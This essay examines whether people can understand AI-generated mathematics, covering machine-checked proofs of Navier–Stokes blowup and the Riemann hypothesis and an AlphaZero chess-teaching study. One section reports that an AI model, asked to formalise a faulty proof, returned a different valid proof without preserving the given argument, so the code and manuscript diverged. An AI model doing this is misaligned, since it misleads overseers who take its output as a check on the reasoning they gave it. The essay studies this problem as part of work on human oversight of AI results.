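Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead without working through every day in between. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls processes that allow no such shortcut *computationally irreducible*. The only way to find their outcome is, in effect, to go through the steps.

His best-known candidate is Rule 30, which acts on a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell takes its left neighbour's previous colour if the cell and its right neighbour were both white, and the opposite of that colour otherwise. Starting from a single black cell, the middle column soon looks random. Nobody had proved whether the colour of a given cell in that column can be found faster than by running the rule, so in 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling the question.

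A computationally irreducible process can still have a short description. For example, the starting row, the rule and the number of steps fully specify the row that a cellular automaton produces after a billion steps. But there may be no explanation of why the middle cell in that row is black that is much shorter than the history of the billion steps. If a system based its advice on such a process, an engineer could learn the rule in a minute and still not see why it led the system to recommend closing her bridge.

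A system can behave simply overall even when its details are irreducible, as a gas does despite the motions of its individual particles. There may be no shortcut for predicting the exact path of a crack through a steel hanger, but anyone can see that a hanger that has lost half its thickness to rust is unsafe.

### Long explanations and the shortest possible one

Finding a long proof shows that a proof of that length is enough, but not that every proof must be nearly as long. This would be true even of a 17-million-line machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if one were found. Ruling out a short proof takes a separate argument, like the one Haken gave for resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle.

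It may be impossible to prove that a particular rule has no short description. In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin, a founder of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, proved that a consistent formal system cannot prove that any particular object's complexity exceeds some fixed limit. Suppose mathematicians could prove that no program of up to ten pages computes some particular rule. Someone could then write a program that searches all possible proofs in order until it finds one that proves this about some rule, and then computes that rule. If the search program were shorter than ten pages, it would contradict the proof it had found. It probably would be that short for the axioms mathematicians ordinarily use. So they could probably never prove that a particular rule on the twenty questions has no exact ten-page description, although almost every such rule has none.

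The theorems refute some versions of the claim that AI insights can always be distilled. Some rules an AI system could follow have no exact description short enough to learn, and some theorems have no readable proof from a fixed set of axioms. But the theorems neither refute nor support the optimist's more careful claim about insights people must act on. That claim allows for harmless errors and the use of new concepts and axioms, and it requires an explanation of one conclusion, not of everything the system might do.

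## How specialists came to understand an AI proof about fluid equations

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page proof about fluid equations, along with a version that software could check. Mathematicians largely agreed that the result was correct, but at first they learned very little from the manuscript. By November two specialists had rewritten the whole argument so that others could follow it. The theorems about length don't estimate how long people take to understand an AI insight, but this episode is one example with known dates.

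### What the equations ask

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, write them as

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f,  ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure and f is any outside force. The term Δu represents viscosity, the internal friction that evens out differences in speed. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed.

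For about ninety years nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. The alternative is a *blowup*, in which the speed somewhere in the fluid grows without limit in a finite time. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* compares this to water that circles a bathtub drain faster and faster until its speed is infinite. Real water can't do that, so a blowup would mean the equations had stopped describing real fluids. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward.

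According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's system proved that a fluid that starts at rest can blow up when a smooth outside force pushes it. This would settle the two of the problem's four official versions that allow such a force. It leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force.

About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof at once and found it in 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages. OpenAI's staff helped by showing them a solution that other agents had found to a related problem without viscosity, and by passing useful ideas between groups of agents.

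### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so that software can check every step. The user first writes the theorem as a formal statement. Each step of the proof must follow, by fixed rules of logic, from axioms, definitions or results that Lean has already checked. If a step fails, Lean rejects the proof. Users can type "sorry" in place of a missing step while they work, but a finished proof contains no such gaps and adds no new axioms.

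A finished Lean proof shows that a result is correct, provided that its formal statement matches the question mathematicians meant to ask. Writing such proofs used to take enormous labour. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, starts from a rule of thumb that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes forty hours, and supposes that research takes twenty times as much effort. At that rate, people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise OpenAI's 166 pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did it in 17. The factor of twenty is a guess, and the 17 hours measure elapsed time, not labour, but formalisation clearly takes much less effort than it used to.

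In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a *logical* proof, which a machine can check, from an *intelligible* proof, which gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp and use elsewhere. They argue that a logical proof used to come with an intelligible one, because nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without first grasping its main ideas. A checked proof was therefore good evidence that somebody understood the theorem, but OpenAI's Lean proof provided no such evidence.

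### The first readers

The day after the release, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News that he didn't think any human had completely verified the proof (*AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). Two weeks later, mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct, mainly because Lean had accepted it. But James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that as it stood, "the paper doesn't teach us much".

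Gómez-Serrano complained that the manuscript did not explain which parts were important, which were routine or how the ideas built on one another. In September it was hard to tell whether this was because a simple idea had been explained badly or because the idea was too intricate for people to follow even when explained clearly. Gómez-Serrano did expect that serious rewriting could make the manuscript useful.

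The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were already doing that kind of rewriting on a closely related proof. They had used AI tools to find a blowup in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and confirmed it in Lean. Scientific American reported that the AI's English explanation was barely readable, so the pair worked through the steps one by one to understand them.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, calls such work *digestion*. People take a proof they already believe is correct and reorganise it until they understand it and can reuse it. This involves finding out which lines matter and why the author needed them, rather than just checking that every line is correct.

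### The idea in the proof

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, explained the OpenAI proof in two papers, without claiming any original mathematics. They posted the first in September and finished in November with *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026).

The first paper constructs a vortex that spirals inward and stretches along its axis. Each time the width of its core halves, the speed slightly more than doubles, so the energy per unit volume slightly more than quadruples. The core's volume shrinks by a factor of nearly eight, so its total energy roughly halves, and the speed can grow without limit while the energy stays finite. Each halving takes a quarter as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into a finite time.

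The vortex alone does not solve the problem, because the terms of the equations fail to balance in a ring-shaped layer around its core. An outside force could balance them only by becoming infinite. The problem requires a smooth force, so the fluid's own motion has to balance them instead.

In the second paper, Lei and Ren do this with tiny ripples, which they call pulses. A ripple pushes fluid back and forth equally, so its velocity averages to zero. But the momentum it carries away from the axis depends on the product of two velocities, one pointing outward and the other around or along the axis. If both vary like cos x, their product varies like cos² x, which averages to one half. Ripples can therefore transport momentum steadily even though they produce no average flow. Lei and Ren set the strength of the ripples so that this transport cancels the imbalance in the vortex.

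This works only for some vortices. The momentum a ripple transports is proportional to the square of the ripple's strength, so changing the strength can't reverse the direction of transport. Two families of ripples that carry momentum in different directions can therefore cancel only imbalances that lie between those directions, in a region called a cone. The vortex needs a shape that keeps its imbalance inside the cone, which explains much of the elaborate work in the first half of the proof. This requirement also answers part of Gómez-Serrano's complaint, because it shows how one half of the argument depends on the other.

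The ripples must themselves obey the laws of fluid motion. The difference in speed between neighbouring layers of the vortex first strengthens each ripple, and then viscosity damps it. Each ripple therefore lasts only a short time and stays within a small region.

The first round of ripples leaves smaller errors, and these may point outside the cone. Lei and Ren correct them by adding weak ripples with the same pattern as the original ones. If the original strength is 1 and the addition is b, the transport is proportional to

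(1 + b)² = 1 + 2b + b².

The term 2b can be positive or negative, so the correction can point in any direction that two families of ripples allow. The much smaller b² becomes part of the error for the next round. Repeated rounds make the remaining error shrink faster than any power of the core's width, so the outside force stays smooth up to and including the moment of blowup.

### Evidence of understanding

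Lei and Ren revised the argument as well as its wording. They introduced a simpler model to explain the flow in the vortex's core and removed some intermediate pressure calculations that OpenAI's proof had used. People who can change an argument while keeping it valid probably understand much of it, though stronger evidence would come from other mathematicians who had learned the proof from their account.

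Other specialists used the construction to study a related case. In September, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol listed several of its properties in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026). They observed that OpenAI's force is smooth but not *analytic*. An analytic function's values in any small region determine its values everywhere else. They then proved that a class of similar flows stays smooth when the force is analytic. Knowing a condition that rules out this kind of blowup is close to what an overseer would need to judge a new case. However, they could have taken the properties from the manuscript without following every step that led to them.

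Lei and Ren's more readable version of the proof fills two papers and about 280 pages, compared with 166 pages for OpenAI's original. They made the proof easier to follow by explaining what each part was for and keeping explicit calculations. A reader can learn the central idea in a page or two, but not how to carry it out. The length of the full proof was therefore a poor guide to whether people could understand why it worked.

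The idea was also close to things specialists already knew. Lei and Ren trace its ingredients to earlier work on how short waves grow in moving fluids, and to convex integration, a technique that uses rapid oscillations to produce a chosen average effect. The agents had combined these ingredients in a new way. The case shows that an unreadable text can contain an idea people are able to understand, but it is weaker evidence about insights that depend on concepts nobody has yet formed.

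### A written proof and a different Lean proof

On 6 October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) published *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, which compared OpenAI's Lean code with its manuscript and found that the two did not match. The paper first illustrates the problem with a school-level example, proving that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is incorrect because at x = 0 it equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. They asked the model to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Lean accepted this proof, although the argument the researchers had supplied was wrong.

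They found two similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the manuscript controls the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, because it relies on a slightly different infinite sum. The other mismatch is larger. To show that two solutions are identical, the manuscript and the Lean code divide an integral differently, use different inequalities and arrive at different bounds.

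Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the manuscript is wrong. The extra derivative is probably harmless, since the functions can be differentiated any number of times. But a reader who doubts a step in the manuscript cannot resolve that doubt by citing Lean's acceptance of the code.

This happens because an AI system translating a proof revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and Lean does not check whether the code preserves the original reasoning. If the written argument contains a mistake, the system can succeed only by finding another argument. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program could guarantee faithful translation of every mathematical text. People can still compare a particular proof with its code, but the researchers found this delicate and very time-consuming.

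*OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Hansen thought the Lean code did contain a real solution. OpenAI replied that its models might have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the case for the theorem would be stronger, but mathematicians who studied the manuscript would not have been studying the proof that Lean checked.

The county engineer could face a more dangerous version of this. Suppose the AI system gives her a certificate that the bridge is unsafe and a clear explanation that its hangers are corroded. The certificate passes her check, but it is based on a weakness in the deck. She will be right to close the bridge, but she may reopen it after repairing only the hangers. She needs to know whether the certificate verifies the explanation as well as the conclusion.

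### Conditions that helped

Mathematicians had unusually good reasons to work on this proof. It answered one of the most famous questions in their field, and Martin Hairer of the Swiss university EPFL told NPR that everyone had expected this Millennium Problem to be the next one solved. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge had already been using the same broad approach.

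The Lean proof also helped, despite the mismatch. A specialist who spends two months on an unreadable manuscript risks finding a fatal error in it. The Lean proof had made it much less likely that the theorem was false, so the effort was likely to be worthwhile even if parts of the text needed repair.

Nobody had to act on the result by a particular date, either. If the county engineer had received the proof on 8 September with a month to decide, her deadline would have passed before Lei and Ren published the second half of their account. She would also have had few colleagues to help her, and no certificate can check the steel in her bridge the way Lean can completely check a theorem.

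### The October papers

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reviewed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI claimed to have solved 63 per cent of the problems in full and special cases of another 27 per cent. Complete Lean proofs came with 42 per cent, but nobody had yet confirmed that their formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal in research mathematics.

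Counts of the checked results vary. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, reported in Information Age (2026) that OpenAI claimed to have formalised 300 of the main results, nearly twice as many as 42 per cent of 372, which is about 156. The figures may come from different dates or count different things.

It is harder to say how many of the papers people can read. One of Lee's senior colleagues found a solution to one of his favourite problems and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected the paper immediately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) was more hopeful in *The Mathocalypse*. He had no doubt that mathematicians could do many kinds of new things with the ideas in these papers once they understood them.

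That could take 124 person-years, if two people spent two months on each of the 372 problems. Most of the results are probably easier to understand than the Navier–Stokes proof, but few will attract as many volunteers. More proofs also kept arriving. By 24 November, when Aaronson (2026) published *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic had released proofs of the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis and of a major conjecture in computer science.

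OpenAI tried to organise some of the work of explanation. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes how the company handled a further set of results in late October. OpenAI published the mathematics for anyone to explain. It also published a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture in computer science, and recruited a group to examine and explain the disproof, including the people who had proposed the hypothesis. Members of such groups receive academic credit for what they write, which gives experts a reason to spend time on proofs they did not discover.

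### The withheld physics proof

OpenAI handled the third result differently. It claimed to have a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. In early November OpenAI was still withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it.

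OpenAI had announced that the Lean version was finished on 16 October, more than five weeks after its models produced the written proof. But outsiders who had seen neither the code nor the formal statement could not tell exactly what it proved. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) points out that OpenAI's announcement did not specify what "existence" of the theory meant. The announcement also did not mention the *mass gap*, the other half of the Millennium Problem on Yang–Mills theory.

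In September OpenAI had announced an independent group to advise it on reviewing and sharing mathematical results, though not on how fast to pursue them. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, based at the Institute for Advanced Study, called for the immediate release of the Yang–Mills details. In Rost's terms, the withheld Yang–Mills proof is opaque, and outsiders cannot yet tell whether it is also incomprehensible. Lei and Ren could start work on the Navier–Stokes proof as soon as OpenAI published it, without waiting for a committee to decide it was ready.

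## A machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no one yet understands

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had earlier helped make the Euler proof readable, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper. Unlike the Yang–Mills proof, which had been withheld, this one could be downloaded by anyone, but nobody could follow it.

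Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some that are easy to find, lie on a single line in the complex plane. If he was right, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value, as Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Alpöge and Claude worked on the problem from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge chose the direction, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. According to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*, he also described himself as not well versed in automorphic forms, the highly symmetric functions on which the proof depends. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the surrounding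 mathematics.

### What the Lean community checked

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed full confidence in the proof. Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. The communities' checks answered four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had asked eight days earlier about any AI-generated Lean proof, as Torres (2026) describes in *No. 035*.

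The first is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge used the statement already in Mathlib, which the communities say experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted, although CzechCrunch's early report said that experts still had to establish that the meanings matched. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described the Mathlib statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit his proof.

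Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same raw proof file. One of them used a machine with no network connection and matched all 61.5 billion bytes of the file, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

The third is whether the code proves that statement. The code might have redefined a term somewhere in its 17 million lines, so that the theorem labelled "Riemann hypothesis" was actually trivial. The communities therefore wrote a separate file that contained the statement and relied only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to the statement in that file.

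The last question is whether the proof is valid or exploits a bug in Lean. Volunteers ran several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided set theory is sound. The volunteers ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof so malicious code in the original could not interfere.

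A valid proof could still depend on an assumption added as an axiom. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He checked five theorems, including versions of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and help mathematicians study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19.

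All the checkers were given the same formal statement, so their agreement is no evidence that it correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. That judgment was made by the people who vetted the statement, which was unusually easy to vet because it is short and uses standard definitions.

Mathematicians can now use the theorem without understanding its proof. Hundreds of papers and books explore the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis, and those consequences no longer depend on an unproved assumption. But mathematicians can't tell from the checks which lines contain the new ideas, why the method works or where else it might apply. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and said that no human understood it yet.

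### How long it would take to read

According to Alpöge's note, written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. At ten pages a day, one person would need about 68 years to read them. A hundred people could split the pages and finish in 250 days, but each would have read only 2,500 pages. The code took 21 hours to compile on a powerful machine, after which the checker con-leche checked the proof in about 3 minutes 15 seconds and another checker, nanoda, took about 28 minutes.

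On 23 November Alpöge said the 250,000 pages had been a joke. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he also wrote that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and that much of it might be unnecessary.

The joke doesn't establish how long a written version would be, but people can count the lines of code. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter Lean versions two days later, one meant to be readable and the other to be as compact as possible. The table uses fifty lines to a page.

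| Version | Lines of Lean | Pages | Time for one reader at ten pages a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alpöge's original | 17.4 million | 347,000 | 95 years |
| Readable version | 300,000 | 6,000 | 20 months |
| Compact version | 76,000 | 1,520 | 5 months |

In five days, the time needed to read the proof at ten pages a day fell from a lifetime to a few months. That pace may not be realistic for Lean, and a page of the compact version may be harder to follow than a page of the longer one. Even so, the original length was clearly a poor measure of how much mathematics a reader would have to learn.

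IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* explains how the team shortened the proof. Volunteers had already found that the final argument needed only 6.6 per cent of the original code. The rest developed tools for that argument, many of which were established theories that Mathlib did not yet contain. Deleting unused code removed only about 8 per cent, and the volunteers never got the shortened version to compile.

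Sernau's team instead expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications that spanned the original files, and then packed the result back into definitions. They also replaced some parts with different arguments, including everything connected with Vandiver's conjecture, an old problem in number theory.

The changes to the Riemann proof are much weaker evidence of human understanding than Lei and Ren's changes to the Navier–Stokes proof, because Claude wrote all the new code and documentation while the researchers gave direction and advice. Lean would reject any change that broke the proof, so the team could revise an argument without fully understanding it. No mathematician had read the whole proof when the short versions appeared.

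### What people know about the argument

Mathematicians already know the broad plan of the proof. An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into one hard estimate and two steps that specialists understand well.

Suppose the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.6, to the right of Riemann's line at 0.5. Certain weighted counts of the primes up to x would then swing above and below their expected values by amounts that grow roughly like x^0.6. The hard estimate shows that, over long and arbitrarily distant ranges of x, suitable combinations of these counts never exceed their expected values by more than about x^0.5. When x is 10^20, x^0.6 is 10^12 but x^0.5 is only 10^10. For large enough x, the swings would exceed the limit, so no such zero can exist.

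The same reasoning rules out every zero to the right of the line. The relevant zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line, so there are none to the left either. According to the guide, checkers have confirmed these two steps separately, assuming the hard estimate, so a reader can learn them first and then concentrate on the estimate.

The estimate adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, according to extracts from Alpöge's note on the blog thezvi. Stepanov's method finds an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by using a function that is zero several times over at each solution. For example, a non-zero polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at every solution, there can be at most 100 solutions.

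Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of repeated zeros. Using ideas from a simpler case, Alpöge and Claude imitated repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one automorphic form into another. Claude suggested the chain's length, which is about √X links for studying primes up to X, or about a thousand links for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this detail to astonish other mathematicians.

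Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the basic argument in fifteen steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes the proof as constructing objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. These properties constrain each other, just as a positive whole number divisible by 2^40 cannot be smaller than 2^40.

A mathematician who has learned this outline knows roughly what the proof does, but probably could not say whether the method would work for another family of functions, or repair it if it failed. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Few people know all of that well, so a team may have to work together to understand the proof.

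### Written accounts so far

Rubinstein is also writing a longer account with help from several AI systems. The 22 November version had 265 pages, and several intermediate results still lacked proofs that people could easily follow. Root.cz describes two fuller accounts, one of 1,155 pages by Bartosz Naskręcki and one of 1,687 pages by a project called rh-lean-roadmap. AI systems contributed heavily to both, and no independent reviewer had gone through either in full by the end of November.

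These written accounts may not match the Lean code, a risk that the Lean-only release had avoided. Torres notes that Alpöge's proof, as first released, could not have the kind of mismatch Bastounis and colleagues found in the Navier–Stokes proof, because it had no written argument to compare with the code. Links from the text to the relevant Lean code help readers look for mismatches, but someone still has to compare the two.

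On 29 November the organisation Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to another family of zeta functions. Its Lean proof compiled but relied on three additional axioms meant to represent published theorems, and nobody had yet confirmed that they did. Such an extension would normally suggest that someone understands the method, but if AI systems did most of the work, it is no better evidence of human understanding than the shorter code is.

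### Whether Alpöge should have waited

Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad told The New York Times it was "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal told Nature that Alpöge should have first written an account that people could understand.

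Alpöge had expected from the start that others would simplify the proof enormously, probably right away. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议*, he later said that some of his results as a student had taken him almost ten years to write up, and that he had wanted to act more responsibly this time.

Events in the weeks after the release partly support him. Other people checked the theorem within a day and began explaining it almost immediately, which they could not have done if he had withheld the code until he understood it. But he could have cleaned up the code first, and he accepted criticism for not doing so. Volunteers spent days trying to trim material that Anthropic then replaced.

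Conrad's objection points to a real drawback of the proof, though it gives no reason to doubt the theorem. Mathematicians who cannot see why a step is necessary would usually ask the author. Alpöge can explain the strategy he chose, but he may know little more than they do about the parts where Claude worked faster than he could follow.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a very different proof attempt, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil said that several people using AI models had reported problems in it. Masullo's draft was written for people to read, but it had not passed the checks that Alpöge's code had. A mathematician who only needed to know whether the theorem was true would do better to rely on the code.

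### Tao's ranking

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results by how far people had digested them. Alpöge had worked on all three:

- The most digested was a proof that the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written a version that people could read.
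- Next came a proof of the same kind of blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations. Its paper was technically readable and its strategy broadly clear. Alpöge and Buckmaster had used a computer to find an approximate solution, then proved that an exact one lay nearby. The paper still needed a proper professional rewrite.
- The Riemann proof came last, because it existed only in Lean.

All three had Lean proofs, so the ranking mainly reflects how much work people had done to explain them. It does not show that humans cannot understand the Riemann proof, although the amount of mathematics involved may make it much harder to learn than the other two. Tao expected that digesting the proof would take some time, and thought having a human author to consult would help. Aaronson expected it to take years.

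Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* claims that Fields medallists are starting to understand the proof, but does not name any or say how much they understand. Lei and Ren needed about two months to explain a 166-page manuscript that combined ideas specialists already knew. At the end of November, the Riemann proof had been available to mathematicians for only ten days.

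## Experiments in teaching people what AI systems have discovered

The mathematicians studying the Riemann proof have taken no test of how much they have learned, but in board games and puzzles, researchers can test people before and after they study an AI system's ideas. The most ambitious experiment of this kind used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched inside AlphaZero for ideas that human players lacked, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. They published the players' raw scores in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

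### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into lists of numbers called activations, one list per layer. Schut and colleagues mainly used a layer with 16,384 activations. They represented a concept as a *direction*, a list with one weight for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives the position a score, which should be higher when the concept is more strongly present.

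Before moving, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and chooses the most promising. The researchers assumed that it often prefers one line of play because some concept is more present in that line than in the alternatives. They therefore looked for weights v that score the chosen line at least as highly as a worse line at every step t:

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t).

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations at step t in the chosen line and the worse one. If AlphaZero's plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Many lists of weights satisfy these conditions, so the researchers took the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which makes most of them zero. (A list containing only zeros would satisfy the conditions trivially, so the calculation also has to exclude it.)

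For example, suppose a position had only three activations, (4, 1, 6) in the chosen line and (4, 3, 2) in the worse one. The weights (0, 0, 1) would score the lines 6 and 2, so the third activation might reflect AlphaZero's reason for its choice. Because one comparison could easily mislead, the researchers used several worse lines that branched off at different moves. They also used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. These positions were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training.

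This produced many directions, some of them useless. A direction might apply to only one position or represent something every chess player already knows. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) had already found many familiar human concepts in the network, even though it was trained without human games.

The researchers first kept only concepts they could teach to another network. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept being taught. They trained it to imitate the finished version on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

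They then tested the remaining concepts for novelty. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than those from human games, however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1 per cent, so fewer than 2 per cent of the original concepts survived both filters.

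The novelty test identifies patterns that are less typical of human games, at least as AlphaZero's network represents them. It cannot show that no human has had the idea, since players may know an idea but rarely reach positions where it applies.

### What four grandmasters learned

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. The researchers illustrated each concept with positions where the concept's weights scored AlphaZero's chosen line higher than a worse one at every step, then filtered the positions for quality.

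The players first chose a move in four positions for each concept. They then studied the same positions with the continuations AlphaZero preferred. Nobody named the concepts or explained them in words. Finally, the players chose moves in new positions illustrating the same concepts. The researchers had randomly divided the positions between the first and last tests, and they counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. They published the scores without the players' names.

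| Player | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. (The journal gives player 4's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 out of 16 better than the 7 out of 15 it prints.)

One player's score rose from zero to two out of four on a concept that involved restricting the opponent's pieces while improving one's own. In a position from the first test, the player moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis,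 the player called the detour clever.

Another concept involved giving up a pawn to control space. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a position before studying the concept, but missed its move in a new position afterwards. The player had considered the right move, advancing a pawn on the edge of the board, but rejected it because Black could answer with a rook move. In AlphaZero's evaluation, this reply would leave the rook badly placed.

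Players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final test but chose another, perhaps because they trusted their old habits more. The scores may therefore understate what they learned. The researchers also had trouble describing the concepts. They acknowledge that it may not be clear what two of their examples of one concept have in common.

### How much the chess experiment shows

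The results are encouraging, but four people is a very small sample. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11 per cent of the time. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept is statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. But the standard error calculated from their counts is at least 0.32, so the evidence is weaker than they report. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

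The study also had no control group, and seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's surprising moves might have taught the players to look for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think such experienced players would be less susceptible. A control group of grandmasters could have studied equally difficult AlphaZero positions that did not share a concept. The researchers made roughly this comparison with their student networks. A network trained on one concept improved most on that concept but also got better at random positions, so some of the grandmasters' gains may have been general too.

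Because of the teachability filter, the grandmasters saw only concepts that a network had already learned from examples, so their success does not show what share of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn. The 97.6 per cent of concepts that the filter removed are not necessarily beyond people, since many were probably familiar ideas or patterns that applied to one position. The method would also miss any concept that AlphaZero does not represent as a single direction.

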